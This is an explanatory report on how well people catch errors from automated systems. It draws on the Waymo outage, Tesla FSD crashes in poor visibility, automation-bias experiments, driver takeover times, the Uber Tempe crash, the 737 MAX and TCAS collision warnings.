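The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 was unfamiliar because so many traffic lights were dark at once. Waymo's cars already had a rule for a dark traffic light and had coped with smaller outages. On 20 December, they crossed dark junctions for about five hours before serious trouble began. The number of dark lights was a problem for the company's staffing more than for any single car.

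Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early deployment and was adapting them to its current scale. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the episode an "operational management failure". That description is fair but incomplete, because the software was designed to ask for help and wait, on the assumption that somebody would be free to answer.

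The harm to other people was greater than the number of stationary cars suggests. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reported after a hearing in March that Waymo vehicles had delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and had blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency crews 31 times and once waited 53 minutes.

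In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026), a Waymo director says that cars warned of a power cut "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at traffic lights that are out. This prevents a backlog of requests because the cars no longer ask an agent whether they can go. The change is worthwhile if agents nearly always said yes, but less so if they sometimes stopped a car from making a mistake. Waymo has the records from the day of the outage and could publish the share of requests in which the agent disagreed with the car's plan.

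### Tesla's cameras in poor visibility

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a driver remains responsible. NHTSA began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal.

NHTSA describes glare and airborne dust as ordinary road conditions, but they were hard for Tesla's FSD because it relies only on cameras. Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced software that is supposed to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated and warn the driver. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software did not detect the problem or warn the driver until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never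 detected it.

Tesla started work on an update in June 2024, seven months after the fatal crash and one day after reporting it. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. The company later announced a way of processing raw camera data that it said eliminates the effect of glare, but in March 2026 NHTSA still did not know which cars had it.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, refers to a 2024 update that turned the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA asked for the reasons for these changes and any study of their effect on drivers. A quieter alert is easier to miss, though there may be a defensible reason for it, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that goes off too often. NHTSA notes in the letter that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system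 had reached its limits or that they had to act.

The investigation is now an engineering analysis, in which NHTSA examines a suspected defect in more depth. It covers 3.2 million vehicles, up from 2.4 million, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*. In its *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to complete several answers, including those on its alerts and on changes meant to reduce false alarms.

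### Detecting that a system is out of its depth

In all three cases, much depended on whether the system could detect inputs beyond its limits, which engineers call out-of-distribution detection. A detector scores how unfamiliar or uncertain each input is and signals when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more of the dangerous cases but raises more false alarms.

The separation scores that Mammen and colleagues measured imply rough false-alarm rates, if the uncertainty scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width. At a separation of 60, Qwen3.5-9B's figure in glare, a threshold that catches 90% of the wrong answers also flags about 82% of the right ones. At 67, its figure on clean images, catching 90% of the wrong answers would still mean flagging about 75% of the right ones, and a driver would soon switch off a warning with so many false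 alarms.

Purpose-built checks can do much better. The one in *Visual Grounding in Zero-Shot Vision-Language Control* reached a balanced accuracy of 95.4% on cases not used to develop it, meaning its miss rate and false-alarm rate averaged 4.6%. When it abstained on about 18% of cases, the average fell to 2.7%. But the skipped cases still need an answer, and they are probably the ones where a driver would most want help.

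No public figures show how often the detector in millions of Teslas correctly detects a problem, gives a false alarm or misses a real problem. NHTSA has asked for these figures, and for how many of the training images showed fog, glare or dust. The nine crashes show that the detector can miss a problem, but not how often it does, because nobody outside Tesla knows how many times it warned a driver in time.

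A correct alert can also come too late. For example, a car travelling at 90 km/h, or 25 metres a second, might be approaching a stationary vehicle that its cameras have lost in the glare. If the driver needs 1.5 seconds to respond and then brakes at 5 m/s², the car travels 37.5 metres before braking starts and another 62.5 metres before it stops. The alert therefore has to come at least 100 metres before the stationary vehicle, or 4 seconds away at that speed.

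If the alert comes 3 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle, the car hits it at about 57 km/h. With 2 seconds, it hits at about 80 km/h, and with 1.5 seconds or less, the driver has not begun to brake before impact. A laboratory test could count the detector as successful in all of these cases because it fired correctly. Tests need to score whether it fired early enough to be useful to the driver, which in fog or low sun often means while the view is still getting worse. Slowing the car automatically at the first sign of trouble would also help, since a lower speed gives the driver more time to react, whether or not they have noticed the alert.

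When a car asks for help, someone must also be available to answer, and the answer must be correct. Waymo's cars asked for confirmation at dark traffic lights, but too few people were free to give it. In January, a Waymo car promptly asked for help at a school bus but received a wrong answer.

### Is brittleness a permanent limit?

Missy Cummings has argued that such failures come from the way these systems learn. Her paper *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021) defines brittleness as an algorithm's inability to adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Computer vision works from the bottom up, building edges from pixels and objects from edges. People do this too, but they also reason from the top down, using their expectations and knowledge of causes to fill in what they can't see. For example, a driver who sees a few inches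 of lane marking at the edge of the snow can infer where the rest of the marking runs.

Cummings ranks driving tasks by how much uncertainty they involve. Keeping in lane is a skill, and stopping at a stop sign follows a rule. Recognising a stop sign behind leaves takes knowledge, and dealing with several contradictory signs takes expert judgement. Machine learning does well on the less uncertain tasks and poorly on the more uncertain ones. In one of her examples, a driverless shuttle stood still while a lorry slowly backed into it. The lorry driver expected the shuttle to move back, as a person would have, but it had no rule for that and could not reverse.

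According to this argument, collecting more data fixes one gap at a time but does not supply the missing kind of reasoning. Each new sensor or type of weather needs another large set of examples.

Cummings's argument needs updating in one respect, because she wrote before developers put vision-language models into cars, and those models have plenty of expectations. Xie and colleagues found almost the opposite of the problem she described, since GPT-4o's expectations were strong enough to produce an answer with no picture at all. Systems still lack a dependable way of weighing expectation against evidence. The school-bus fault fits her ladder well, because the software had both of the rules it needed and applied the wrong one.

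In a post that NHTSA quotes in its July letter, Tesla says that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, and concludes that FSD can "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". At that rate the fleet covers about 75 billion miles a year. If there were a million equally common kinds of odd event, and a car met one event every 1,000 miles on average, the fleet would meet each kind about 75 times a year. A person who drives half a million miles in a lifetime would meet about 500 odd events in total.

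Learning across a fleet is a great advantage, but a fleet learns from an event only if someone or something picks it out of the recordings, labels it correctly and changes the software without breaking anything else. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, and NHTSA thinks Tesla may have under-reported them as a result. Waymo's bus problem began with an update to the software's predictions.

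Waymo's record is the better evidence for the reply. Waymo had corrected all 3,067 affected cars eight weeks after the first known bus incident, faster than any driving school could retrain that many people, though the later incidents show that the correction was incomplete. The company's low overall crash rate also suggests that unfamiliar events inside its operating domain have not been common or severe enough to outweigh the benefits of a driver that is never drunk or tired.

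People also fail in strange conditions, as the drop in human scores on corrupted images shows, but they mostly fail independently. One driver may freeze at a dark traffic light while the next goes through. When thousands of cars run the same software, a situation that one car can't handle can stop all of those nearby at once. This is how cars came to block fire engines during a power cut.

Some failures occur in common situations. Cummings told Physics Today that her team had driven several recent car models towards an inflatable pedestrian a couple of hundred times, at 40 mph and with the driver's hands off the wheel. One driver-assistance system now on sale could not detect it reliably. A person crossing the road is among the most common things a car has to stop for, so a lack of training examples is unlikely to explain the failure.

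## Whether a person can catch a wrong output in time

A person who has to act on a system's advice protects others from its mistakes only by noticing them. The remaining risk is a product of two chances:

chance of harm from bad advice = chance that the output is wrong × chance that the person fails to catch it, given that it is wrong.

Suppose a system is wrong once in 1,000 times. If the person catches 90% of its errors, bad advice gets through in 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 of cases, or 1 in 10,000. If they catch only 30%, it gets through in 0.001 × 0.7 = 0.0007 of cases, which is seven times as often. To make up for the less watchful person, developers would have to cut the system's error rate to about 1 in 7,000.

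The words "given that it is wrong" matter because the machine and the person often fail in the same situations. A controller and a conflict detector may rely on the same faulty altitude report, and fog can obscure the road for both a driver and the car's cameras.

For example, suppose fog is present in 1% of cases. The system is wrong 5% of the time in fog and once in 2,000 times otherwise, or about once in 1,000 overall. Its supervisor catches 90% of errors in clear weather and 30% in fog. If a test planted errors at random moments, the supervisor would catch about 89% of them, which implies about one uncaught error in 10,000 cases. But about half of the real errors happen in fog, so the true figure is about 4 in 10,000.

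People also do harm by rejecting good advice. When 999 of 1,000 outputs are right, a person who rejects 2% of the right ones rejects about 20 good outputs. That does little harm if their own choice is nearly as good, but a crew that wrongly rejects an instruction to climb may stay on a collision course. A person who rejected every output would catch every error, so *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests should measure both how well people catch errors and how often they accept correct output.

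### Professionals with time to think

Most of the recent experiments that give professionals wrong advice in their own field come from medicine. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a researcher playing the nurse and a screen of AI recommendations. The doctors chose doses of two drugs, then saw the doses the AI recommended and said whether they would stop a machine that was about to give those doses.

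The doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations, or 92% counting the cases where they asked for a senior colleague's opinion. That rate is high, but the errors were easier to catch because the doctors had about seven minutes per patient and no deadline, and the unsafe doses were extreme. The doctors also stopped 29% of the safe recommendations. At those rates, if one in 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, they would stop about 290 safe ones for every unsafe one the system made.

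A third of the recommendations in this experiment were unsafe. Doctors would surely stop fewer good recommendations from a system that was nearly always right, but they would probably also check it less carefully. Nearly all such experiments use high error rates, because errors would otherwise take too long to appear. The catch rates they report may therefore be higher than they would be for systems that rarely fail.

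Radiologists were much less accurate when given wrong suggestions in a study by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With wrong suggestions, the share of correct ratings fell from 82% to 46% among the most experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among the least experienced.

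The intensive-care doctors had committed to a dose before they saw the advice, which may explain part of the difference. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), 28 pathology experts also made their own judgments first. They estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimates. The AI improved their performance overall, but in about 7% of cases wrong advice led them to change a correct judgment.

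Automation bias may be weaker among people doing their own jobs. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that matched their work, while five of the other nine used paid online workers, who had little reason to check anything. A pilot has far more at stake than an online worker, but Dratsch's radiologists were experts at their usual task and still followed much of the bad advice. People also corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work, in an experiment with 2,784 participants cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

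### When the clock is running

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) tested 35 trauma clinicians, who listened to descriptions of injured children and decided whether each needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. Each recording lasted about a minute and a half, and a countdown gave the clinicians until 30 seconds after it ended to decide. In some cases, a display showed a recommendation when the recording ended, and a quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

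Clinicians gave a wrong answer in 34 of the 71 decisions where they saw a wrong recommendation, but in 26 of those 34 they had chosen the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In 31 of the 71 decisions they had already chosen the right answer, and they changed it only twice.

This stubbornness also made the clinicians ignore good advice. When a correct recommendation contradicted an answer they had already chosen, they kept their answer 51 times and changed it 15 times. Recommendations still helped overall, raising the share of correct decisions from about 56% without support to between 64% and 68% with it, and the clinicians took no longer to decide.

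People with only seconds to respond followed wrong advice almost as often as correct advice in the first of two other experiments. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, had students steer a simulated ship away from collisions. A decision aid recommended a turn, and the student had eight seconds to pause the simulation and choose a turn. The 72 students in the first experiment followed 72% of the correct recommendations to turn and 68% of the wrong ones. In the second experiment, with 56 students and a less reliable aid, the figures were about 75% and 57%.

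The catch rates were thus 32% and 43%, close to the lower figure in the worked example. The participants were students at home with nothing at stake, so they do not represent ships' officers well. However, they knew that the aid made mistakes and got a score after every trial, which may have helped them catch errors.

Studies disagree on whether time pressure makes people more likely to follow automated advice. Rosbach and colleagues found that a time limit did not change how often automation bias occurred, but it made the resulting errors larger because the experts gave the AI's estimate more weight. They also cite an earlier study in which people relied less on automation in urgent situations. In Tatasciore and Loft (2024), participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission, and they caught fewer errors when they had 12 seconds than when they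 had 25. Airline pilots are a special case because they train to comply with collision warnings at once.

### Does a person improve on the machine?

A person who catches only a modest share of wrong outputs can still improve the results if they reject few good ones. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. It fell short of the better one by 0.23 standard deviations, which researchers conventionally call a small difference.

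The results depended largely on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the results 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's own.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe a set of experiments that used the same design for three tasks: classifying satellite images, classifying bird photographs and spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was 73% accurate at each. On bird photographs, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, so leaving the decision to them was still 4 points less accurate than using the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves.

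As a system becomes more accurate, the person checking it is more likely to be less accurate than the system, and a larger share of their overrides will be mistakes. This complicates the case for having a person approve every output. But the pooled experiments are weak evidence about rare disasters. They date from 2020 to 2023, most counted all errors equally, and few tested conditions like those in a cockpit. A person who wrongly overrides a machine ten times with minor consequences, but once prevents a crash, would get a low accuracy score.

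### How long drivers take to resume control

A driver who spots an error still has to take over in time. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) reviews 100 articles on how drivers resume control after an automated car issues a takeover request. It cites a meta-analysis in which the mean takeover time, measured from the request to the first deliberate steering or braking, was 2.72 seconds across studies, but individual studies' means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

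Designing for the mean takeover time would fail many drivers, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. In the earlier motorway example, a driver had about 5.3 seconds before braking had to start. The table shows estimates of how many drivers would respond too late in four groups from the studies Liang and colleagues list. The last column assumes takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a common shape for data with a long tail.

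| Driver and situation | Mean | Standard deviation | Estimated share slower than 5.3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no other task, light traffic | 2.58 seconds | 0.97 | 1.5% |
| Younger, on the phone, heavy traffic | 3.66 seconds | 1.24 | 10% |
| Younger, reading, light traffic | 3.61 seconds | 1.79 | 14% |
| Older, reading, light traffic | 4.33 seconds | 1.84 | 24% |

The second and third groups have almost the same mean time, but more drivers in the third are late because its times vary more. The readers were in less urgent situations than the others and might have responded faster in an emergency. Most of these times come from driving simulators. In one set of real-car data, the mean times for each manufacturer ranged from only 0.83 to 3.10 seconds.

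*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) proposes that the car predict how long a particular driver will need to take over, then add a buffer. This could work well when the car knows minutes ahead that its motorway section is ending, but it can't help when the cameras detect a stopped lorry late. Liang and colleagues also warn against asking drivers to take over too early, because they may think the request is a false alarm if they see nothing wrong.

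### Supervising driver assistance on real roads

In most cars that steer and brake automatically today, the driver is supposed to watch continuously and step in without being asked. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of such cars. They reviewed recordings to exclude planned manoeuvres, such as turns and stops at red lights, which left 6,206 takeovers during ordinary lane keeping or car following.

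Drivers began to act before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering. This is good evidence that many drivers watch the road and intervene on their own initiative. Because there is often no request to take over, takeover times measured from a request are a poor guide to this kind of driving.

The danger often kept growing after drivers intervened. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was closing on the vehicle ahead when the system disengaged. They compared the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed, in the five seconds before and after disengagement. In 78.5% of these cases, it was lowest after the driver had taken control. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after disengagement, during which a car at 108 km/h travels 36 metres.

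A driver who touches the brake has not yet dealt with the danger, so the car should not withdraw its collision-avoidance support at that moment. Wang and Zhou recommend that it keep assessing the risk while the driver's braking builds up.

The takeover data don't measure how often drivers catch a wrong output, because they leave out every case in which a driver should have intervened and didn't. The drivers may also be more attentive than most, since they used openpilot, or at least recorded their journeys with it, and this add-on driver-assistance system appeals to enthusiasts. In Cummings's simulator study, people's brain activity dropped after about 20 minutes at the wheel, which is a reason to doubt that drivers stay attentive on a long, uneventful drive.

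### Why most alerts can be false

If people can't watch reliably, the machine can alert them when something is wrong. The trouble, as with the warnings for airports without a tower, is that hazards are rare. Take a detector that catches 96% of hazards and gives a false alarm in 4% of safe situations, and suppose that one situation in 1,000 is hazardous. In 100,000 situations:

- 100 are hazardous, and the detector raises an alert in 96 of them.
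- 99,900 are safe, and it raises an alert in 3,996 of them.

Only 96 of the 4,092 alerts, or about 2%, are real. Although the detector is "96% accurate" by either measure, a person who ignored every alert would be right about 98% of the time. Half the alerts would be real only if the false-alarm rate fell from 4% to about 0.1%.

People usually respond to alerts more often than the alerts prove real. If drivers only matched that rate, they would respond to about one in 50 alerts, and the detector would be almost useless. In Pharmer and colleagues' second experiment, students' compliance fell only from 81% on easy problems, where the aid was never wrong, to 73% on moderate ones, where it was wrong 27% of the time. These errors were wrong turns, which are harder to spot than false alerts, and Pharmer and colleagues note that false alerts may damage trust more because they are especially noticeable.

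People's stated trust in a system is a poor guide to whether they will comply with it. In the first ship experiment, differences in stated trust accounted for only about a fifth of the differences in compliance. USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, concluded from a simulator study of 17 military aviators that self-reported trust is not enough to predict their use of automation. A survey showing that drivers trust their car's warnings would therefore be weak evidence of how they respond when one sounds.

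Designers can reduce false alarms by delaying the system's response until a hazard is more certain, but this leaves the person less time to act. Uber's engineers made this tradeoff in a test car that killed a pedestrian.

### Tempe, 2018

On the night of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's automated test cars hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. The car had been approaching at about 44 mph with a safety operator behind the wheel. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

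The software kept changing its classification of the woman, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not track her movement across the car's path. It detected that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second pause at this point to prevent false alarms from making the car brake or swerve violently. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began to slow down.

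The operator had been looking down at a phone streaming a television show and looked up about a second before the impact. The board named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for weak oversight of its operators and for doing too little about their complacency. Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, and it disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving.

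If the car could slow at 7 m/s², an alert at the first detection would have given the operator about four seconds to start braking. The actual alert left 0.2 seconds, too little time for even a person who looked up instantly to respond. The operator could have prevented the death only by watching the road unprompted, hour after hour, in a car that usually drove itself without trouble. Uber's design depended on that vigilance when its software was least reliable.

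### The 737 MAX

Boeing relied on trained pilots in the same way. Its 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be pitching up too steeply. MCAS used conventional rules, not machine learning. It took input from one sensor at a time, and that sensor was wrong on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in all.

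Boeing had considered that MCAS might push the nose down when it shouldn't. In the safety assessment for certification, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within about four seconds. A US House committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and had judged the result catastrophic.

The safety board found a deeper flaw in the assumption, which was that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to an unexpected nose-down movement without simulating the sensor failure that would cause it. In the real flights, the same bad sensor also shook the captain's control column to warn of a stall and set off warnings about speed and altitude. The crews had to find one fault among several alarms, some of them false. The cause of the wrong output also made it harder to catch, which is the linked failure described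 at the start of this section.

Boeing had also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew did not know it existed. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft dived into the sea. A day earlier, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely, with help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit. A crew could therefore recover from the fault, but this was much less certain than Boeing had assumed.

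After the Ethiopian crash, regulators required changes to the design of MCAS as well as better training, even though pilots knew about the system by then. The revised MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once per event and leaves the pilots enough control to overcome it. These changes make a wrong output less likely and give the crew more time if one occurs.

### What training, displays and explanations can add

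A defender of human oversight can argue that people missed the errors in these cases because they were poorly prepared. Boeing told pilots too little, and Uber supervised its operator badly. On this view, people would catch far more errors with proper training and better displays.

*Trustworthy AI* (2025) studied how UK air traffic controllers use their present tools, which are not dependable in all circumstances. The controllers still work safely because they have learned, from daily use and from colleagues, where the tools go wrong and how to work around them. This works when a tool's weaknesses stay the same, but a software update can suddenly change them, as happened when Waymo's cars started to drive past stopped school buses.

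Teaching people beforehand how a system works takes up none of the time they have to make a decision. Pharmer and colleagues told students in advance that the ship aid took the rules of navigation into account. An earlier version had ignored these rules, and students had often rejected its advice when it broke them. With the new aid and instructions, students accepted 61% of its correct advice to turn left against the rules, up from 48%. They also followed 68% of its wrong recommendations, down from 85%. The improvement is large, but it comes from comparing separate experiments, and students still followed most of the wrong advice.

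Displays that give people more information as they decide have a mixed record. In the second ship experiment, half the students saw the aid's confidence in each recommendation. They followed 61% of its wrong advice, while those without the display followed 51%, a difference that could easily be chance. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues had better results with a simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles. Participants decided faster when the display gave more information, and both faster and more accurately when it gave recommendations. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, concludes from Airbus and Boeing cockpits that the interface can contribute to automation bias even in highly trained pilots.

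Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explanations nor confidence levels significantly changed how well people and AI performed together. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that a language model's explanations changed how much people relied on its predictions but did not make people more accurate. The most persuasive explanations also made people respond much more slowly. Timing began only once the whole explanation was on the screen, so the full delay was longer.

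Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think past experiments did not test explanations fairly. They reanalysed the studies that Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled and found that participants were told the right answer afterwards in only 10 of the 74. When people got explanations without this feedback, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people got both, the pair did better by 0.30, though the uncertainty range includes zero. No study varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies may explain the difference.

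If explanations need feedback to be useful, learning from them is hard in urgent transport work, because emergencies are rare and the outcome often doesn't show whether the advice was right. A crew that climbs on instruction and passes safely above another aircraft may never find out whether they would have collided otherwise. Simulators can provide this feedback, since an instructor can replay the encounter with the advice ignored and plant errors for the crew to catch.

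A person can also think through the options before an emergency. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested 32 airline pilots with tools for choosing where to divert. In one scenario, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. Some pilots had a tool that let them explore possible airports during normal flight, and several of them already had a plan when the emergency began, which they could use or check against the system's advice. Other pilots had a tool that only gave recommendations once the emergency had begun, and they more often started from its first suggestion and looked for reasons against it.

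Preparation helped less when events didn't match it. In a second scenario, an engine failed, and the aircraft had flown on for several minutes by the time the pilots had secured it. In a third, the destination airport closed, but most pilots had prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. A driver on a motorway could prepare in the same way, by noting which lane is free in case the car needs to swerve, but would have to update the plan every few seconds, which takes nearly as much attention as driving.

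## Collision warnings in the cockpit: people obeying a machine within seconds

Pilots who hear "Climb, climb" from the collision-avoidance system TCAS II have only seconds to respond. They can't weigh the instruction as they would a suggestion about where to divert, so airlines train them to decide in advance to follow it. Many US airliners have had to carry TCAS II since 1993, which makes it one of the longest-running tests of people carrying out a machine's urgent instructions.

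*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) reports that jet airliners now fly eight times as many hours a year as in 1970, yet their rate of mid-air collisions has fallen almost a hundredfold, to about one in 650 million flight hours. Radar, procedures and training also improved over those years, so TCAS explains only part of the fall. Simulations suggest that TCAS cuts the risk of collision by a factor of about 8 if one of the two aircraft has it, and by a factor of about 62 if both have it and both crews respond.

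### From a radio reply to an instruction

TCAS II sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, once every five seconds for distant traffic and once a second for a possible threat. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS II calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. It then estimates the time to closest approach by dividing the distance by the closing speed. For example, two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots are roughly 30 seconds from closest approach.

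When that time and the predicted miss distance fall below set thresholds, the system first issues a traffic advisory so that the crew can look for the other aircraft. If the threat grows, it issues a resolution advisory. To choose one, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, and picks the direction that leaves more height between the aircraft. According to the FAA, if both directions leave enough, it prefers the one that does not cross the other aircraft's altitude. It then picks the gentlest instruction in that direction that achieves the required separation of 300 to 700 feet. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the requirement is 400 feet. "Do not climb" would leave too little, so the system advises a descent at 1,500 feet a minute rather than 2,500.

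If both aircraft carry such a system, the system with the lower transponder address chooses its instruction first and sends the other a message, either "do not climb" or "do not descend". The second system may then choose only a compatible instruction, so one crew goes up and the other goes down.

All of these projections include the pilot, who should respond within five seconds and then pull or push with a quarter of the force of gravity. From level flight, it takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. The height gained t seconds after the advisory is therefore about

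25 × (t − 5 − 1.55) feet,

where 1.55 seconds allows for the gradual build-up of speed. With a 25-second warning, a crew that responds on time gains about 460 feet, and a crew that takes ten seconds gains about 335. With a 15-second warning, the figures are about 210 and 85 feet, so the slow crew has lost more than half of its protection.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

Late that evening, a Tupolev airliner carrying 69 people, most of them children, and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was working two radar positions alone. The display that should have warned him of conflicts was off for maintenance, and controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach him by phone. German investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds.

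| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews hear "Traffic, traffic". |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend quickly. |
| 36 | As the Tupolev starts down, its TCAS calls "Climb, climb". The Boeing's calls "Descend, descend", and its crew descends. |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction, and the Tupolev crew acknowledges it. |
| 22 | The Boeing's TCAS calls "Increase descent". |
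| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a TCAS descent, but the controller, busy with another flight, misses it. |
| 8 | The Tupolev's TCAS calls "Increase climb". |
| 0 | The aircraft collide just below 35,000 feet. |

All 71 people died. The Tupolev's co-pilot had pointed out that TCAS was commanding a climb, but a captain answered that the controller was guiding them down. Obeying the controller was understandable, because the crew had contradictory guidance on which instruction to follow. The danger arose because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller while the Boeing's crew followed TCAS. The aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had obeyed TCAS, and probably also if the Boeing had had no TCAS and had stayed level.

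Two airliners had nearly collided in the same way over Japan in January 2001, when one captain followed a controller's instruction to descend although his TCAS advised a climb. The other airliner was also descending, and he pushed the nose down hard to pass beneath it. About 100 people on his plane were hurt.

Katz and colleagues explain that international rules now require pilots to follow the advisory even when it conflicts with an air traffic control instruction, and that a controller who learns that a crew is responding must stop giving that aircraft instructions on separation. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes FAA guidance that a crew that does not respond "effectively takes responsibility for achieving safe separation".

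The case for this rule is that TCAS has exchanged messages with the other aircraft and recalculates every second, although a controller knows far more about the traffic. The controller's radar picture may be several seconds old, and speaking to the pilots takes more seconds. The controller also learns about an advisory only if a pilot finds time to report it.

Engineers also changed the software. TCAS can reverse an advisory during an encounter. Europeans had observed weaknesses in this function when one aircraft did not follow its advisory, which led to a proposed correction in 2004 (MIT Lincoln Laboratory, 2018). The FAA's booklet on the resulting version, 7.1, says it improves reversals in a "vertical chase", where both aircraft climb or descend together. A European Union regulation (2025) requires larger turbine aeroplanes to use version 7.1 or its successor, ACAS Xa.

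### Do pilots obey?

In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) of Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic management, used a year of radar data to check how crews over the busiest part of Europe responded to advisories. They measured each aircraft's vertical speed eight seconds after the advisory and judged it by two methods. The strict method compares it directly with the required speed, while the other allows for five seconds of reaction time and the time an aircraft needs to change its vertical speed.

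| Response after eight seconds | Strict method | Allowing for reaction time |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% |
| Too weak | 24% | 31% |
| No response | Not a separate category | 9% |
| Opposite direction | 34% | 1% |
| Excessive | 5% | 4% |

The pilots' and controllers' associations IFALPA and IFATCA give an alarming account in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, which reports that only 38% of advisories were followed correctly and that 34% of crews "even manoeuvred in the opposite direction".

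The second figure is mostly an artefact. About two-thirds of the advisories told the crew to level off, and these aircraft were often climbing or descending at more than 2,100 feet a minute, or 35 feet a second. The standard response allows 5 seconds to react, and levelling off from that rate takes another 4.3 seconds. Eight seconds after an advisory to stop climbing, a crew that responded correctly would still be climbing at about 650 feet a minute, and the strict method could count this as the opposite response. Michalski and Drozdowski also suspect that the method over-counts opposite responses.

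The gentler method's results are still concerning, especially for instructions to climb or descend. In its combined results for these 270 advisories, crews followed 31%, responded too weakly to 39% and did not respond to 23%. In one case without a response, two aircraft passed 24 feet apart vertically and less than a nautical mile apart horizontally. Fortune (2015) reported earlier Eurocontrol research in which about 25% of pilots failed to take the correct evasive action, rising to 36% for follow-up alarms.

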